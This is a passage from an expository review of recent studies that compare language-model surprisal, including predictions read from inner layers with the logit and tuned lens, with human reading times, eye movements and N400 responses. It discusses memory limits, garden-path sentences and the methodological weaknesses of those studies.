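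These results conflict with the earlier ones for several reasons:

- **Clark and colleagues.** Bu and colleagues found that ALiBi lowered the match in all their two-layer models, including those trained on 2 billion fragments from the same source that Clark and colleagues used. But they trained for ten passes through the text and averaged over three random starting points, whereas Clark and colleagues trained one model per condition. Their significance test also allowed the effect to vary between readers and documents, which makes it harder for a gain in a few places to count as a general one.
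- **Kuribayashi and colleagues.** The 2022 study deleted whole words from the input of finished models. In the 2026 study, the limit applied throughout training and counted fragments of words, and information could still travel further back by passing through more than one layer. All the models were also small, and among them better prediction went with a better match (a correlation of −0.92 between perplexity and PPP). Limiting such a model costs it predictions that it could have used.

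The last point suggests a way to reconcile the findings. Shortening the context did not help the small English models in the 2022 study, and memory limits did not reliably help similar models in the later studies. The clear English gains came from larger models, which predict too well to match readers. Hiding context could help them just by weakening their predictions, as raising the temperature does. This explanation works less well for Japanese, where the small models improved too, and none of these later studies tested Japanese.

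### The n-gram hypothesis

Michaelov and Levy (2026) propose in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* that reading times in ordinary text mostly follow simple statistics of short word sequences. They attribute this to the eyes moving on before the brain has finished with the context, an explanation that doesn't depend on forgetting.

Michaelov and Levy argue that the time a reader spends on a word can't depend on a complete understanding of everything before it, because the eyes move on too soon. Judging by an electrical response called the N400, the brain takes roughly 300 to 500 milliseconds after first seeing a word to activate what it knows about that word. Responses that researchers associate with fitting the word into the sentence come later still. But readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and the eyes need 110 to 150 milliseconds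 to prepare each movement. Michaelov and Levy calculate that the decision to leave a word typically comes no more than 450 milliseconds after the eyes first reached the word before it. At that point the reader has probably not yet fitted the previous word into the sentence.

This argument is not enough to support the hypothesis. Even if the previous word is still waiting for integration, the reader may well have integrated the words before it, and could combine that understanding with the previous word's identity. This context would be slightly outdated, but much richer than a 2-gram. Michaelov and Levy do not rule out such influences, but they expect them to have little measurable effect in ordinary, coherent text.

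Their evidence comes from three families of language models, examined at many points in training. The more closely a model's surprisals resembled 2-gram surprisals, the more strongly they correlated with first-pass reading times. The correlations for this relationship were very high, between 0.97 and 0.99 across the three families and two English corpora. But the data points are far from independent, because models change gradually and in similar ways during training.

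The analysis also used plain correlations with reading time, without first accounting for word length and frequency as PPP does. In a separate experiment with n-grams counted from large collections of text, word frequency correlated with most reading measures about as well as 2-gram surprisal did. Some of the apparent sensitivity to the preceding word may therefore be sensitivity to frequency. The Chinese results of Zhu and colleagues also complicate the finding, because their largest model became less similar to n-gram surprisal but still matched reading times on a novel. In English, though, the pattern held for GECO, which also uses a novel.

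### Reading forward and rereading

All of these explanations concern how well surprisal predicts the time readers spend on a word, mostly in text they find easy. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested difficult sentences. They recorded the eye movements of 368 people and compared them with 409 sets of surprisal estimates, including some from models with memory limits.

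One of their garden-path sentences was "The suspect sent the file deserves further investigation after the murder trial". Readers at first assume the suspect sent the file and have to revise this at "deserves". Adding "who was" before "sent" removes the ambiguity, so comparing the two versions shows how much difficulty the ambiguity adds. Timkey and colleagues first estimated how surprisal relates to reading behavior in ordinary sentences, then used that relationship to predict the extra difficulty in the ambiguous ones. The table gives averages for three kinds of garden-path sentence, at the word that resolves the ambiguity.

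| Effect of the ambiguity | Readers | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the word, when the eyes then move forward | +17 ms | +12 ms |
| Rate of jumping back to earlier text | +92% | +8% |
| Time before moving past the word, when the eyes first jump back | +313 ms | +29 ms |

Surprisal came close to explaining the slowdown when people read on, but left most of the rereading unexplained. Neither a steeper relationship between surprisal and reading time nor any other formula using surprisal alone would fix this, because reading times differed greatly between words with similar surprisal. Among words with a surprisal of 12 to 15 bits, readers who jumped back took an average of 802 milliseconds to get past the following word in ordinary sentences and 1,840 milliseconds in garden-path sentences.

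The two models that simulate forgetting, based on lossy-context surprisal, did not close the gap. They performed much like the others, and larger models with more training did worse. This supports the 2022 paper's caution about eye movements. Gaze duration covers only the time before the eyes leave a word, so it leaves out the time people spend going back over the sentence. Memory may still be involved in that later stage. One explanation Timkey and colleagues consider is that readers go back when they fail to retrieve an earlier word they need. That difficulty would be separate from how predictable the next word was.

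## The 2025 and 2026 studies: comparing a model's inner layers with readers

The 2021 and 2022 studies used only a model's output probabilities. A large transformer computes these through dozens of layers, each revising the result of the one before. In their 2025 study, Kuribayashi and colleagues calculated a next-word prediction from every layer. For ordinary reading, predictions from the inner layers usually matched people better than the output did. They argue that earlier work underestimated large models because it tested only the last layer.

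### The logit lens and the tuned lens

At each position in a text, every layer of a transformer produces a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes it to the next layer. Normally the model uses only the last layer's vector to make a prediction. It rescales the vector (layer normalization), then multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each word fragment in its vocabulary, which gives every fragment a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

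The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies these same steps to the vector of an inner layer and skips all the layers in between:

$$p_l(w \mid \text{context}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(h_l)\big)_w$$

Here $h_l$ is the vector at layer *l*, $W_U$ is the output matrix, and the subscript *w* selects the probability of the word *w*. This probability gives the word's surprisal at that layer.

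Suppose an inner layer gives "Presley" a probability of 1/32 after "Elvis", and the last layer gives it 1/2. The surprisal is then 5 bits at the inner layer and 1 bit at the last layer. If people still spend time on the name, the inner layer's surprisal will match their reading times better.

An inner layer may store information in a form that the output matrix does not suit, which makes the logit lens less reliable in early layers. The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer:

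$$p_l(w \mid \text{context}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(W_l h_l + b_l)\big)_w$$

In the tuned lens, $W_l$ and $b_l$ are trained on ordinary text to bring each layer's prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. Neither lens uses reading times, so a match with readers does not come from fitting the lens to them. But the model itself never uses these inner predictions, and they depend partly on which lens researchers choose.

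### The design

Kuribayashi and colleagues tested 30 models from the GPT-2, OPT, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. The models had 14 million to 72 billion parameters and 6 to 80 layers. Ready-made tuned lenses were available for 14 of them.

The paper counts 15 English datasets, although its results cover 17 combinations of text and measure. Two of the four measures are gaze duration and self-paced reading time. The third is how long people take over each choice in the Maze task, where they build up a sentence by repeatedly choosing between two words, only one of which is a plausible continuation. Because they have to process each word before moving on, less of the effort spills over to the next one. The fourth is the N400 brain response, a negative swing that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears.

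The baseline regression included the length and frequency of the current word and the two before it, plus the surprisal of those two earlier words. PPP therefore measures only what the current word's surprisal adds. The team also averaged the data over readers first, so the scores are not comparable with those from 2022.

### Results by layer

The table shows PPP computed with the logit lens, multiplied by 1,000. The columns run from the earliest fifth of the layers to the last, and each value is an average over that fifth and all 30 models. "Fillers" are unrelated sentences that researchers mix into an experiment to hide its purpose.

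| Text and measure | 1st fifth | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee, gaze duration | 14.13 | 14.78 | 14.92 | 13.38 | 9.84 |
| ZuCo, gaze duration | 38.10 | 38.13 | 35.59 | 29.82 | 15.94 |
| UCL, gaze duration | 22.11 | 23.39 | 22.83 | 15.77 | 6.53 |
| UCL, self-paced reading | 22.88 | 22.21 | 19.30 | 11.45 | 4.77 |
| Natural Stories, self-paced reading | 9.85 | 9.75 | 8.44 | 5.68 | 2.67 |
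| Fillers, gaze duration | 6.66 | 5.83 | 6.48 | 7.31 | 10.36 |
| Fillers, self-paced reading | 7.83 | 10.89 | 14.39 | 14.18 | 14.35 |
| Natural Stories, Maze | 1.18 | 3.00 | 5.69 | 12.06 | 23.77 |
| Fillers, Maze | 5.39 | 3.01 | 5.08 | 21.97 | 60.89 |

The last fifth of the layers was the worst match for gaze durations and self-paced reading times, in all three corpora of ordinary text and in Natural Stories, but the best match for Maze times. The contrast is clearest in Natural Stories, because people read the same stories in both the self-paced and Maze tasks.

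The differences look large as ratios but are modest in absolute terms. In these regressions, PPP depends on how much surprisal reduces the variance that the baseline leaves unexplained:

$$\text{PPP} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{baseline}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{with surprisal}}}$$

On Dundee, a score of 9.84 corresponds to a reduction of about 1.9% in the remaining variance, and a score of 14.92 to about 2.9%. Using the middle layers instead of the last ones therefore explains about one percentage point more of that variance.

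Which layers score highest also depends on the lens. With the tuned lens, the Dundee score is highest in the first fifth of the layers (17.10) and falls steadily to 10.49 in the last. The more robust finding is that the last layers match gaze durations worse than earlier ones. The results don't establish that readers resemble one particular part of a model, such as the middle.

The improvement on Dundee came mainly from long and infrequent words. This fits the earlier finding that large models predict rare words too well to match readers, because inner layers make less confident predictions for those words.

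The maintainers of Natural Stories corrected its misaligned reading times, and the journal version of the study uses the corrected release. In this version, tuned-lens surprisal's scores for fitting self-paced reading times are 47% to 63% lower than in Kuribayashi and colleagues' preprint, which used the misaligned times. The correction is the likely cause, because the set of tuned-lens models and the scores for Dundee and Maze are the same in both versions. The earliest layers still matched best after the correction.

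### Do slower responses match later layers?

Kuribayashi and colleagues propose that layers correspond to stages of human processing. The eyes usually leave a word before the N400 peaks, so gaze duration might reflect an early, shallow stage and the N400 a later one. To test this, they fitted a regression to 23,154 PPP scores. Its coefficients imply these changes in PPP (times 1,000) from the first layer to the last:

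| Measure | Change in PPP |
|---|---|
| Gaze duration | −11.0 |
| Self-paced reading | −7.6 |
| N400 | +2.4 |
| Maze | +51.7 |

The trend is much stronger for Maze than for the N400. With the logit lens, the last fifth of the layers was best in only three of the eight N400 datasets, and the first fifth was best in two. In the UCL corpus, the N400 score falls from 56.86 in the first fifth to 22.58 in the last with the logit lens, but rises from 11.31 to 37.11 with the tuned lens. The regression's p-values are very small, but neighboring layers of the same model give similar scores, so the scores provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

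Other measures contradict the proposed link between speed and depth. The P600 is a brain response 500 to 700 milliseconds after a word, later than the N400, but in the preprint's analysis of the UCL corpus, the earliest layers matched it best (69.52, against 7.39 in the last fifth). The earliest layers also best matched second-pass gaze duration, the time people spend on a word when they come back to it (241.76 against 3.97). Kuribayashi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not confirm the link beyond the four measures in their main analysis.

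They did rule out one confound. Researchers often record the N400 only at the end of a sentence, where people may also be working out what the whole sentence means. When they restricted every measure to the ends of sentences and clauses, the regression still placed the N400 and Maze later than self-paced reading and gaze duration.

### Model size and the choice of layer

Kuribayashi and colleagues found the familiar inverse scaling when they used each model's last layer, with larger models predicting reading times less well. When they used each model's best layer, larger models generally matched people as well as smaller ones or better. They describe this as smaller, human-like models being nested inside large ones. This could reconcile earlier findings that small models seemed better at predicting reading times while large models seemed better at predicting brain responses.

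Maze times on Natural Stories are an exception, because larger models matched them worse whichever layer the team used.

The main objection is that the team picked the best layer for each dataset by its score on that dataset, then reported that same score. If the last layer is among the candidates, the best layer can never score below it. Large models also have more layers to choose from, which gives them more chances of a high score.

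Averaging over each fifth of the layers avoids most of this problem, because it doesn't depend on finding a single best layer. The middle fifth does best on Dundee. If we use that same fifth for the other six sets of gaze durations and self-paced reading times, it beats the last fifth by a wide margin in four, practically ties with it in one (14.39 against 14.35), and does worse in one. The advantage of inner layers in ordinary reading is therefore not just a result of choosing the best layers after seeing the results, although it doesn't extend reliably to the filler sentences.

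Overfitting by the regression is also a minor concern on Dundee. The difference between the third and last fifths adds up to about 250 units of log-likelihood over roughly 50,000 words, while a single useless predictor would gain 0.5 on average. Overfitting matters much more for the weakest N400 results. In a dataset of 5,000 measurements, a useless predictor would score 0.1 on average on the scale used here, and the ZuCo N400 scores range from 0.07 to 0.18.

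The claim about model size is harder to defend in this way. Kuribayashi and colleagues counted how many of a large model's inner layers beat the best last-layer score in its family, and they describe the typical share as around 80%. On Dundee, the average over the 18 large models is 63%. The share is 94% for the largest Qwen model, 10% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and zero for Pythia 1B. Good layers are common in many large models, so the result does not depend on a few outliers. But a fair comparison of sizes would use some texts to choose each model's layer and other texts to score it.

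### Ten other languages

The team also tested five sizes of XGLM, a multilingual model, on gaze durations in ten languages from MECO. An inner layer beat the last one in 43 of the 50 combinations of model and language (86%). The preprint also included Dutch, Hebrew and Norwegian, which XGLM does not support and the journal version leaves out. It gave the result as 55 out of 66, or 85%, but the 66 is probably a misprint, since five models and 13 languages make 65 combinations.

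Choosing the best layer shifted the trend with model size toward larger models in all ten languages, but larger models did better in only four. Kuribayashi and colleagues suspect the reason is that multilingual models partly work through English in their middle layers. Three German-only models showed a positive trend in German, where XGLM had shown a negative one. Three models are very few for a trend, and nobody has repeated the comparison in the other languages. Japanese was not among the ten, so the study does not show whether using inner layers would remove the reversal from 2021.

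### The proposed link to memory

Kuribayashi and colleagues connect these results to their 2022 study. They compared each layer's surprisals with those of a bigram model and found that the similarity declined with depth (a correlation of −0.92), while similarity to the output of OPT-66B, the best predictor in this comparison, rose (0.95). They suggest that early layers match ordinary reading because these layers use limited context, as people with limited working memory do. The Maze task requires people to use more context, which would explain why later layers match it better.

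The method itself produces part of this pattern. The comparison used the tuned lens, which is trained to bring each layer's prediction close to the model's final one, and later layers start out closer to it. Even the first layer of a transformer can draw on every earlier word in its input, but it has had only one step to combine them. Early layers could therefore resemble bigrams because their processing is unfinished rather than because their memory is limited.

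The paper offers another explanation that doesn't depend on a memory limit. Because of spillover, gaze duration and self-paced reading time may capture only the start of a word's processing, whereas a Maze response comes after most of the processing is done. The study was not designed to distinguish between the two explanations.

### Garden-path and other difficult sentences

Most of the 2025 evidence comes from sentences that people find easy. *Dual Alignment Between Language Model Layers and Human Sentence Processing* (2026), by Kuribayashi, Warstadt and colleagues (without Inui), tested whether early layers also match people on hard sentences.

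They used 19 GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models and existing self-paced reading times from more than 2,000 people. The material consists of 120 sentence pairs, 24 for each of five constructions. Each pair has a difficult version and an easier one:

| Construction | Difficult | Easier |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced relative clause | The girl fed the lamb remained calm | The girl who was fed the lamb remained calm |
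| Missing "that" | The girl found the lamb remained calm | The girl found that the lamb remained calm |
| Missing comma | When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm | When the girl attacked, the lamb remained calm |
| Object relative clause | The bus driver that the kids followed waited | The bus driver that followed the kids waited |
| Attachment | the executive of the assistants who decides | the executives of the assistant who decides |

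The first three are garden-path sentences, in which "remained" forces readers to revise their analysis. For each layer, the team fitted a regression on separate filler sentences and used it to predict how much longer people would take on the critical word and the next one in the difficult version. The predictions were therefore tested on sentences that had not been used to fit the regression.

Every layer of every model underestimated the human slowdown. Early layers predicted almost none, and later layers came closer. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that an early layer responds mainly to nearby words. "The lamb remained" is normal on its own, so "remained" would not be surprising if "the girl fed" had little influence on the layer's prediction. The pattern was much the same with the tuned lens.

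They then measured PPP separately for each word from two before the critical point to two after it. The table shows the correlation between a layer's depth and its PPP for Pythia 12B. A positive value means later layers match reading times better.

| Construction | Difficult version | Easier version |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced relative clause | 0.88 | −0.83 |
| Missing "that" | 0.93 | −0.69 |
| Missing comma | 0.79 | 0.78 |
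| Object relative clause | 0.97 | −0.92 |
| Attachment | 0.80 | 0.04 |

In four of the five constructions, later layers had a clear advantage only in the difficult version. In the fifth, the missing comma, the trend was the same in both versions, so difficulty can't explain the trend there.

The correlations for difficult sentences are positive in 88 of 95 cases, though the paper describes them as consistently positive. The paper also reports a sharper contrast in larger models. This holds for Pythia but not for OPT, where the correlation for reduced relative clauses falls from 0.73 in the smallest model to 0.07 in the largest. Each correlation is based on about 120 words, five from each of 24 sentences, so some variation is unsurprising.

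Kuribayashi and colleagues interpret the results as a "dual alignment" in which people usually read in a shallow way that resembles early layers, and switch to deeper processing when they have trouble with a sentence. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) similarly relates the findings from both years to how much context each layer encodes. The 2026 paper acknowledges a gap in the comparison. People seem to reanalyze a sentence only when something triggers it, while a transformer runs every word through all of its layers and has no equivalent of the switch to deeper processing.

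The authors expect early layers to match forward reading in eye-tracking data and later layers to match rereading. The UCL result for second-pass gaze duration suggests the opposite, but it comes from ordinary sentences, which people may reread for different reasons.

### Measuring the change between layers

If difficult words are those that require deeper processing, the change in a prediction from early to late layers might measure the effort directly. Kuribayashi and colleagues call one such measure the surprisal update. With *P* for the first layer's probabilities and *Q* for the last layer's, it is

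$$\text{SU}(w) = -\log P(w) - \big(-\log Q(w)\big) = \log\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}$$

A word whose surprisal falls from 5 bits to 1 bit has an update of 4 bits. Another measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the two layers' probabilities for all possible next fragments, not just the one that appeared. It takes the average *M* of the two distributions and measures how far each lies from it, using the same relative entropy *D* as Levy's theory:

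$$\text{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}D(Q \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(P \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence was usually the best of the measures they tried, and adding it to the last layer's surprisal typically improved the fit further. But none of the measures predicted a slowdown of even 10 milliseconds in the difficult sentences. The measures seem to capture something about reading in general rather than the difficulty of recovering from a wrong analysis.

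### Predicting reading times from the vectors themselves

All of these methods reduce a layer's vector to a probability for each word. Researchers can instead give the whole vector to a regression, which is called probing. Brain-imaging studies have used probing for years, and *Probing for Reading Times* (2026) applies it to reading.

A good fit with vectors is harder to interpret than one with surprisal, because surprisal gives the regression one number per word, whereas a vector gives it hundreds or thousands, each with its own coefficient. Kuribayashi and colleagues point out that vectors also differ in length between models, which makes it hard to compare models of different sizes fairly.

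The vectors also identify the words. Even in an untrained network, "the" and "archbishop" produce different vectors, and a regression could use the difference to predict that people spend longer on "archbishop". That fit would not depend on anything the model learned about language, so the comparison needs an untrained copy of the same network as a control. Only the improvement over that copy can count as evidence that training made the model's inner states more like a reader's.
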